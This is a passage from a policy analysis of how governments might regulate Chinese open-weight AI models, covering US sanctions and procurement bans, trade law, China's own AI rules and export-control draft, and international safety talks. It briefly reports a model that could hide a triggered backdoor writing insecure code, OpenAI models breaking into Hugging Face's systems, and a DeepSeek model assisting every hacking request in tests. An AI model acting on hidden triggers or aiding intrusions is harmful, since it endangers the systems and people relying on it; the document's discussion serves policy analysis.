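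The cost of testing is another problem. If DoorDash had to spend even $1 million testing each of its 25 Chinese model families, the total would be $25 million. Some of those models cost it only about $5,000 to run, so it would drop most of them. A small startup might go back to OpenAI, so a rule meant to put developers on an equal footing could instead protect the largest ones. Some companies also don't know which model they are using. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 contained Kimi only because an outside developer worked it out.

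A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. A company that adapts a model could be responsible for its changes and for how its product behaves, both of which it can check. Hosts such as Fireworks could test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities once for all their customers and spread the cost, although the weights would already be public by then. Only Moonshot can account for its training data, and making Airbnb or Cursor legally responsible wouldn't give them that information.

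## Sanctions, procurement bans and conditions on market access

A government that can't make Moonshot test its models can still restrict the companies that buy from it, or the goods and money that reach it. The United States has used or threatened several such measures against Chinese AI developers. These measures depend on where a developer is based, whom it works for or how it got its technology, and so far none has depended on whether its models pass a safety test.

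### The dispute of July 2026

*Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Washington had been expecting a White House move on Chinese open models for weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and that American labs saw the models as "essentially stolen goods". On 20 July, within a week of the launch, the news site Axios reported that K3 had revived earlier efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays the milder options that officials were considering, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing.

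Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports. He soon added that Entity List designations were also "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets the officials' statements as an attempt to distinguish ordinary distillation, which American labs also use, from large-scale, covert distillation.

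Much of the American industry opposed a ban. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that an industry letter of 27 July defended open-weight models without mentioning China. OpenAI's support is more surprising than Amazon's, because OpenAI loses sales to these models while Amazon earns money from hosting other developers' models.

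Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of "full AI communism". An Atlantic Council commentary replies that Microsoft's chief executive said much the same in 2000 about Linux, the free operating system. Linux now runs most of the internet's servers, so that alarm now looks misplaced. But Linux could not be instructed to break into a company's network, so its success doesn't settle whether free AI models are safe. Uren reports that Ball also rejected one of the main arguments for sanctions, writing that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation".

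### What each measure reaches

| Measure | Legal basis | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export control rules | American goods, software and private technology going to the developer | Z.ai listed; DeepSeek's listing on hold in June |
| Treasury sanctions | Emergency powers or a law on trade-secret theft | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Threatened in July |
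| Security warnings | None needed | Nothing directly | Joint advisory in September |
| Government use bans | Agency and state orders; bills in Congress | Use by officials and some contractors | In force in some agencies and states |
| General import ban | Would need a new law | All AI technology from China | Proposed in January 2025 |

The US Entity List restricts what people can send to a listed company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a typical entry, under which every item covered by US export rules requires a licence and officials presume they will refuse one. A listing doesn't stop Americans from buying the company's products or downloading its models.

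Adding a developer to the Entity List has little effect on people who use its models, as Z.ai's case shows. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in, and Z.ai has since released the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks.

A listing can make the chips and software a developer needs harder to get, and so more expensive. The higher costs might narrow the price gap with American labs, but they wouldn't add any safety testing. A listing can also hinder partnerships, because an American company would need a licence to share private technology with the developer.

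*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In an April Associated Press report on a White House promise to crack down on distillation, O'Brien cited an analyst who expected similar caution before President Trump's visit to China. If officials suspend a safety rule before a summit, the rule gives developers little reason to invest in safety.

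In November, the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies tied to Megaspeed, a data-centre business, to its export blacklist over the risk that they would divert AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A week earlier, the department had tightened its rules on selling AI chips to outside data centres abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek appears to have been on the list by early December.

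### Sanctions on developers

Treasury sanctions go further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency and block a foreign company's property, which bars Americans from doing business with it. Many foreign banks also stop dealing with a blocked company because they need access to dollars. Another law, signed in January 2023, allows sanctions for significant theft of American trade secrets, which is close to what Bessent accused the Chinese labs of. To use this law, the government would have to argue that the answers a chatbot gives its customers are secret, which could be difficult.

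Sanctions would hurt Moonshot more than DeepSeek, because large American hosts of Kimi K3 would have to end their agreements with Moonshot, and DeepSeek has no such agreements with its hosts. More generally, sanctions would do less harm to a lab that releases its model without conditions than to one that charges for it. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might also protect simply downloading a model.

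The Commerce Department has a separate power, also based on IEEPA, to forbid purchases of foreign technology that it considers a security risk. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The power is the closest existing tool to a ban on Chinese models, although Kaspersky's software relied on updates from the company, while an open-weight model works without them.

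### Warnings and bans on government use

An official warning has no legal force, but a company's lawyers may treat it as a reason to reject a model. On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about Chinese developers distilling American models. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, and describes how they allegedly used resellers and shared subscriptions to hide their requests. Its recommendations are for organisations that want to stop distillation, so an airline choosing a chatbot would learn little from it about which model is safe.

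Governments have imposed their strictest restrictions on their own devices. SecurityWeek reports that several US states and some federal agencies have banned DeepSeek from government devices. The Department of War has barred employees and contractors from using Chinese models on its systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Australia and Taiwan restricted government use of DeepSeek in early 2025, and the Czech government did so that July. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

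The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would extend the American bans to every federal agency. Officials would publish a list of AI models from foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). Agencies could use a listed model only for purposes such as research. WMAL's *Lawmakers Aim to Wall Off Chinese AI from U.S. Government Agencies* explains that a developer could get off the list by showing that it was free of the adversary's influence. Moonshot could therefore stay on the list even if it had an excellent safety programme.

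Newer proposals include the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) and section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence authorisation act, which defines derivative models. Any ban on Chinese models needs such a definition. If it is too narrow, a banned model can return under a new name after a little fine-tuning, but if it is too broad, it could cover a product like Cursor's Composer 2, even though Cursor did most of the training itself.

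A much broader bill from January 2025 would ban Americans from doing AI research and development with Chinese entities, according to AGORA's summary, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It would also prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, which would presumably make it illegal to download GLM. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

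### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees published the results of their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

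The chairs find that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, in ways that are hard to track, and choose them for their price, flexibility and performance. They also find that much of the models' progress comes from copying American ones, that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology, and that the security risks grow as the models improve.

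Some details complicate this account. Bot Mutiny notes that the chairs cite a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. If that is right, the labs get a good deal of American help legally. The chairs also note that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, so the American position has probably improved.

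The Huawei comparison fits AI models embedded in products better than it fits most current uses. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, whereas carriers had to send workers up towers to remove Huawei equipment. The chairs reply that an AI model is harder to trace than a radio, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic government testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Congress had already begun work on part of this in September, with a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress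 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A bill of materials would help with any kind of rule, because customers can't ask for a model's test results if they don't know which model they are using. The ban on federal use would help American developers whether or not their own models were safer.

### Bans by origin and conditions of access

A condition of access serves the purpose of a uniform frontier AI mandate because it lets any developer sell once it has met the same safety requirements as everyone else. A ban by origin does not serve that purpose, since it removes a competitor because of where it comes from.

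Suppose Moonshot has annual revenue of $500 million and meeting American requirements costs it $50 million a year. To cover that, it would have to raise the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro by about a tenth, from $10 to $11 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40, so Kimi would still be much cheaper. That is the right result if most of the price gap comes from cheaper engineering and thinner margins. A ban meant to correct for about $1 of safety work would protect Anthropic from the whole $30 difference.

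The case for a condition of access depends on how it is designed and run. A government could set a test that no open-weight model can pass, for example by requiring safeguards that users can't remove, and so ban these models without saying so. It could also leave Chinese models in a queue for months. If public testers do the work for free, as the British and American institutes did with K3, the developer still saves the money that other labs spend on their own tests. The government would have to charge the developer a fee to put them on equal terms.

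American developers would also have to meet the condition, because a test that only Chinese developers had to pass would be a trade barrier against Chinese models. At present, the federal review is voluntary and reportedly exempts American developers' open-weight models, and the state laws do not cover most of the Claude models released this year.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes something close to a condition of access. It recommends that the government build up evidence about the models before restricting them, rather than ban them or do nothing. The drawback for open-weight releases is that the weights may be public before the evidence is ready.

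### The comparison with a carbon border charge

The EU has already tried to solve a similar problem in climate policy. European steelmakers pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, which gives an advantage to foreign steelmakers that don't. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a border charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Leaving out some adjustments, the charge on a shipment is:

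charge = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne and the foreign steelmaker has already paid €10 per tonne at home, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 10) = €140. This removes the steelmaker's advantage from paying less for its emissions, but leaves any advantage from better furnaces or lower wages.

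An equivalent for AI would charge a foreign developer for the required safety work it had skipped, and give it credit for tests it had done at home. If the required work cost $50 million and Moonshot had spent $10 million on equivalent work, it would owe $40 million. A government could collect the money from Moonshot's paid service, or from cloud companies that sell access to Kimi.

A border charge that works for steel would not work for an AI model that is free to download. Customs officers can weigh steel, and importers have to declare it, but no one declares a download, and a single copy can supply a whole country. A charge set as a percentage of the price would also raise nothing, because the price is zero. The government could charge each user a fixed amount instead, but it would first have to find the users.

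Paying the charge wouldn't make the model safe, either. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can reasonably accept money for it and cut emissions elsewhere. An untested model that can attack hospitals is just as dangerous after its developer has paid $40 million. For AI, requiring the tests makes more sense than charging developers who skip them.

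### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make it easier for a government to justify a safety condition than a ban based on country of origin. Under the WTO's agreement on services, members must treat suppliers from different foreign countries alike. In sectors they have agreed to open, they must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order or human life, as long as a country doesn't use them to discriminate unfairly.

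The United States lost a WTO case on this point in 2005, after Antigua challenged its bans on online gambling. The appeals body accepted that such bans could protect public morals, but ruled that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races. China could make the same argument about a test that exempted American open-weight models.

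The United States would probably answer that AI is a matter of national security, for which WTO rules have a separate exception. It maintains that each country can decide for itself when this exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed, and in 2022 they rejected the security defence of US steel tariffs. The practical risk is small, because the WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to function since 2019, and a country can block a ruling by appealing to it.

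A tariff on downloads would have raised a further problem, since WTO members repeatedly agreed from 1998 onwards not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Bans on government use are the easiest measure to defend, because the WTO's agreement on public procurement protects only companies from countries that have joined it, and China has not.

Chinese retaliation may worry the United States more than a lawsuit would. Beijing has promised to respond to any sanctions on its AI companies, according to Semafor. It has few American chatbots to ban, because Chinese regulators must approve every AI service offered to the public and have approved no American frontier model, but it could retaliate against other industries.

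### The case for restricting Chinese models

Security is the best argument for treating Chinese models differently, because their safeguards are often weak. An August commentary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. A condition on market access could address this, because the tests measure how the model behaves.

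Other security risks are harder to test for. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model, and that nobody can reliably find it by inspecting a system with tens of billions of parameters. A model might pass every test and still write insecure code when it receives a particular signal. If the threat is deliberate sabotage by a developer answerable to Beijing, the model's origin is relevant, and it is reasonable to keep such a model out of a power station.

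The same reasoning is weaker for spying. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology cited by Semafor, argues that the important question is "who owns and operates" the server. Airbnb runs Qwen on American machines, so its guests' messages don't need to go to China. The Czech exception is also based on who runs the server.

The argument from copied technology is partly about fairness. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers without permission, Anthropic paid for research that a rival used to compete with it. The three security agencies say that distillation shortened Chinese labs' development times and cut their training costs, though it does little to reduce the cost of running a model. A government can punish theft even if the stolen model is harmless, but it should then require proof about each developer, because a ban on all Chinese models would also punish a lab that had copied nothing.

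State support is the other complaint about fairness. The House chairs write that Chinese developers are running large losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Once foreign customers depend on a model, its developer can raise prices or restrict the licence, as Sharma also warns. A company that has downloaded a model under a permissive licence has some protection because it can keep using that version forever, but it would lose access to the next version if the developer restricted the licence.

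### The case against

Restrictions would raise costs for some American companies, though probably by less than you would expect from headline prices, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies that need their own copy of a model have fewer alternatives. The strongest American model available to them that way, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi in early December.

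Hugging Face's experience in July shows why some companies need their own copy. OpenAI's models had broken into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents running on GLM 5.2, which worked out the order of events, identified the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days. This approach also kept the data on Hugging Face's own machines.

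If a company can't send its data elsewhere, OpenAI's cybersecurity model for approved teams is no substitute for a model it can run itself. A ban could exempt defenders, but a company that can't use the model until the day of an attack is unlikely to have a copy installed and staff who know how to use it.

The House chairs cite a different attack to argue for restrictions. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have prevented this, because the attacker did not need an American cloud company or licence.

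Critics also worry that restrictions would protect the companies that already lead the market. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says one camp fears that restrictions would benefit only expensive closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's support for the industry's appeal suggests that not all the leaders want this protection. Still, a ban would let them raise prices without improving their products, whereas a test that applied to everyone would not.

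An American ban would have little effect abroad. It would cover American buyers, but companies in Brazil or Indonesia could keep using Kimi and compete with American companies that had to pay more. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models can spread if they are useful and available, even if they are not the best. It adds that sudden American decisions about who may use advanced models have made American AI harder to sell. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts predict that restrictions would not stop China's progress. They would say this whether or not it were true, but Z.ai's record since its listing supports their prediction.

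Allies could make restrictions more effective by adopting the same ones, as the House chairs recommend. They might agree more readily to a common safety test than to a ban on Chinese products, because a test would not require them to take Washington's side in a trade dispute. The EU's AI Act already takes a version of this approach, since it requires the same safety work from Moonshot as from Anthropic. The EU would only need to add a duty for European companies that sell access to Kimi to check that Moonshot had done that work.

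## China's own rules and the prospects for common ones

Moonshot and DeepSeek largely escape American and European safety rules, but China does regulate them. Before either company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model, submit the results to the government and wait for approval. These tests mostly cover political and other unlawful content, and they don't apply to weights that a company publishes for people abroad. China does not yet require developers to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

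### What a Chinese lab must do before and after a launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that the final text exempted research and tools that an organisation develops for its own use.

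A service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing works much like a licence, because officials test the model and the company can't launch until they accept the filing. The CAC had accepted more than 600 services by November 2025.

A 2024 technical document, which has since become a national standard, sets out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data and find 96% acceptable. They must also check 1,000 of the model's answers, of which 90% must pass. They then ask the model 300 forbidden questions and 300 harmless ones. It must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden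 questions and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

That makes 5,600 items to review. If each takes five minutes, the work would take one person about 12 weeks, a trivial expense for a company like Moonshot. Cleaning the training data beforehand and waiting for approval, which often takes months, are bigger burdens.

If the model produces illegal content after the launch, the company must stop it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025 the company has also had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata.

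China keeps adding rules on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes measures from April 2026 in which ten government agencies set out how institutions should review the ethics of their AI research. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao interprets July's developments on ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots as a shift from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk. A draft law against cyberbullying, published on 29 July, would also make online services monitor AI content, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

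The privacy association IAPP reports that several big Chinese platforms suspended their role-play chatbots while they worked out how to comply with some of these rules. Financial regulators are also drafting guidelines that would require banks and insurers to tell the CAC when they use an outside company's model.

Chinese labs pay for compliance work that OpenAI and Anthropic can skip because they don't offer their models in China. This weakens the claim that Chinese labs compete without regulatory costs. But the compliance work does little for safety abroad, because the money goes mainly towards keeping models within Chinese content law.

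### Which rules cover weights published abroad

| Measure | Force | Covers weights published for users abroad? | Addresses catastrophic misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | No | Barely |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Binding | No | No |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding, mostly self-review | Probably, because they apply to research | Indirectly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Voluntary | Yes, in principle | Yes |
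| Industry safety commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Yes | Partly |
| Export-control draft (2026) | Not final, but registration has begun | Yes | Partly |

A lab could publish weights for foreigners without filing anything with the CAC, because uploading a model to Hugging Face does not count as providing a service to the public in China. But most labs offer the same model at home and train it with the Chinese tests in mind, so foreign users get a model that avoids some political topics. They do not get the filters and labels that the lab adds on its own servers.

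The 2024 technical document advises developers to pay attention to catastrophic risks, including models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malicious software or make biological weapons. But it sets no test for these risks, while it requires at least 50 test questions on each of the political risks it lists.

China's most detailed official guidance on frontier risks is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published under the CAC's direction in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product that companies build on it. European and American safety officials would recognise most of these concerns, but Chinese companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

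In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models before release and be open about the models' limitations. The commitments don't specify any level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Z.ai had gone further in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but Z.ai missed the deadline.

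Chinese law could eventually make some of this compulsory. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen AI risk prevention and safety supervision but gives developers no detailed duties. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published a draft of a general AI law.

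One sceptical interpretation is that Beijing writes AI rules largely to help the industry. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the rules offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public and serve to signal the government's support for AI and to coordinate its development. The paper predates the labelling rules and the newer limits on human-like chatbots, which give consumers some protection. Its argument still fits the government's approach to frontier risks fairly well, since the government has discussed those risks at length but required almost nothing.

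### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal is the first Chinese measure that could regularly require a lab to get permission before publishing model weights worldwide.

The draft covers AI models, agents and computing clusters, and applies when a company deploys a model containing listed technology overseas. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June, by contrast, American officials treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

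Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the strictest category, a ban, would apply to the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and to agents that work for the military, central government or critical infrastructure. Companies could export restricted technologies with a licence. An analyst quoted in the article says that "core" large models could not leave China, while "important" ones would need permission.

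Technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper falls outside the controls, so anyone can go on using Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4. A new model's technology isn't public until the lab uploads it. If it includes restricted technology, the lab would need a licence before uploading the model, although the ministry promises a simplified procedure for open-source exports.

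The choice of procedure matters because the ordinary one is slow. Under China's existing export regulations, officials can take 30 working days to approve an application in principle and another 15 to issue the licence once the exporter has a signed contract. That nine-week wait would leave Moonshot about five months behind the best closed models instead of three. The licence also requires a signed contract, and an open release has no foreign buyer to sign one.

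Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft rules appeared, while the ministry prepares the final version. Public comments closed on 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai lab MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the duty began. Either the model didn't need registration or Moonshot completed the process quickly.

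The commerce ministry gives national security as its main reason and says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that could threaten critical infrastructure by writing and modifying malicious software on its own. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also lists protecting core technologies among the official reasons.

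Protecting technology is probably the stronger motive, because the categories depend on what data went into a model and whom it serves. A model trained entirely on public data could have dangerous hacking skills and still fall outside the ban. But if licensing officers took the ministry's point about malicious software seriously, they could ask for test results before a release, which would give Beijing something close to a safety review of open weights.

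China has used this list for bargaining before. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the list. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's algorithm. The new categories could also give Beijing something to bargain with, whether or not they improve safety.

### Why Beijing has favoured open releases

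The labs had their own reasons to publish weights before the government took much interest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that openness helped the company earn respect and attract talent. Foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run the model on their own servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen. A lab short of chips also benefits when others host its model, as Moonshot did in July.

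These reasons suit the government. Its five-year plan of 2021 endorsed open source, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promised support for open-source AI. American chip controls make it hard for Chinese companies to sell computing services abroad, but people there can still download Chinese models. Open models also help China build goodwill with other countries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI just as it began safety talks with Washington.

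Chinese officials might change their minds if the models became too valuable to give away. A solar executive quoted in the Global Times article describes the export list as a way to open up mature technologies while guarding the advanced ones. The executive was talking about solar panels, but the logic applies to AI if Chinese labs catch up, because a country loses little by publishing its work while it is behind and more once it leads.

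Safety could be another reason. In July, Reuters reported in a story carried by AsiaOne that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing what AI could do for cyberattacks. If a Chinese open-weight model had the same abilities, anyone could use it to attack a Chinese bank.

The labs may also choose to close their models to earn more from them. Alibaba kept the weights of its largest Qwen3 model private in 2025. Still, the October draft's special treatment for open source suggests the government wants open releases to continue for now.

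### Three routes to shared rules

By early December 2026, governments were pursuing three main routes to international rules. None of them yet requires a Chinese developer to do anything.

| Route | Does China take part? | Does it cover open-weight releases? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Yes | Not expressly | It puts no duties on developers |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | No | It doesn't mention them | No |
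| Manchester Compact | It could, as a G20 member | The proposal doesn't mention them | No, and nobody has agreed a text |

At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to talk about AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Washington wanted to discuss jointly monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The teams met in September alongside trade negotiations. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

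Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the plan for an incident channel later that month in Washington, and both governments announced another AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). That is the closest either government has come to discussing common duties. A week later the talks had not started, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but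 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

An incident channel also works better for closed models. If someone uses Claude to attack a Chinese company, Anthropic has records of the requests and can tell Washington, which can warn Beijing. But Moonshot may know nothing about an attack on an American company by a gang in a third country running its own copy of Kimi, so Beijing would have no warning to pass on.

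**The Finnish and Norwegian proposal.** On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It calls for compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

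Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission were the first to sign the appeal. The number of countries had reached 26 by 25 September, but the United States and China were not among them (Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026)). Few of the countries supporting the appeal therefore have companies that build frontier AI, though people use it in many of them. Testing before deployment would make sense for open-weight models too, although the appeal has no separate plan for them.

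Finland backed a further pledge in Paris on 9 November, in which governments and large AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The pledge could spread good practice sooner than a new UN body would, but it would narrow the gap with China only if Chinese labs also kept to it.

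**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). He wants four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

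Two of these guardrails, stepping in when AI goes wrong and keeping it from bad actors, would be very hard for open-weight developers to meet. The negotiators could exempt open models, but that would leave out most of China's leading labs. They could instead apply the guardrails before release, by testing models and removing dangerous knowledge from them.

The G20's advantage is that China and the United States are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. But G20 members work by consensus and their declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first.

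### Would China accept equivalent duties?

The optimistic view is that Beijing shares many of Washington's fears. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with a participant in seven years of unofficial talks between the two countries, discusses shared worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The commerce ministry's concern about malicious software fits this view.

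China has joined some international statements on AI. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks with the United States and Britain. In February 2025 it signed the statement from the Paris AI summit, which the other two declined to sign. Both statements were general, so they required very little of China.

Beijing could also introduce safety tests more easily than most governments. Its officials already examine chatbots before launch, and companies are used to waiting for approval. The CAC could add questions about weapons and hacking to the existing assessment, and the commerce ministry could require labs to pass it before publishing weights abroad.

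The pessimistic view starts from the influence China gains as its open models spread abroad. A serious test might show that a lab shouldn't publish its best model, and Beijing would then have to choose between safety and influence. Beijing might suspect that the test was designed to force that choice, particularly if American labs with closed models had helped to write it.

Distrust makes common rules harder to agree on. American officials accuse Chinese labs of theft and restrict their supply of chips, and Lim and Kok list mistrust and competition among the obstacles to cooperation. The American case for dialogue is itself partly about gathering information. Former officials whom Chow cites say the talks offer valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That argument is public, so it may make Chinese negotiators more wary. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international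 body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing may prefer to one designed in Helsinki and Oslo.

There is also no clear standard for China's duties to match. American rules leave out many American models, so Beijing can reasonably decline to impose duties on Moonshot that Washington doesn't impose on Amazon. The EU could more credibly ask China to impose equivalent duties, because EU law already treats Moonshot and Mistral alike.

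China seems more likely to accept parallel rules that it enforces itself than foreign inspectors in its labs. Open weights would make such an arrangement easier to verify than most arms-control deals. If Beijing promised that its labs would remove dangerous biological knowledge before release, British and American testers could download the next model and check. China couldn't check Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models in the same way, so it would probably ask for access to them in return, which Washington would find hard to grant.

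## What outside competition does to regulated developers and to total risk

Unless governments agree on common rules, regulated developers will keep competing with labs that skip some of the same safety work. Compliance adds cents to a $40 price, so its cost probably won't drive away many customers. Delays, refusals and sudden shutdowns are more likely to send users elsewhere. The effect on safety depends on who leaves, since a travel company that switches to a cheaper chatbot creates little danger, but a criminal who switches to a model without safeguards may create a lot.

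### How far behind open-weight models are

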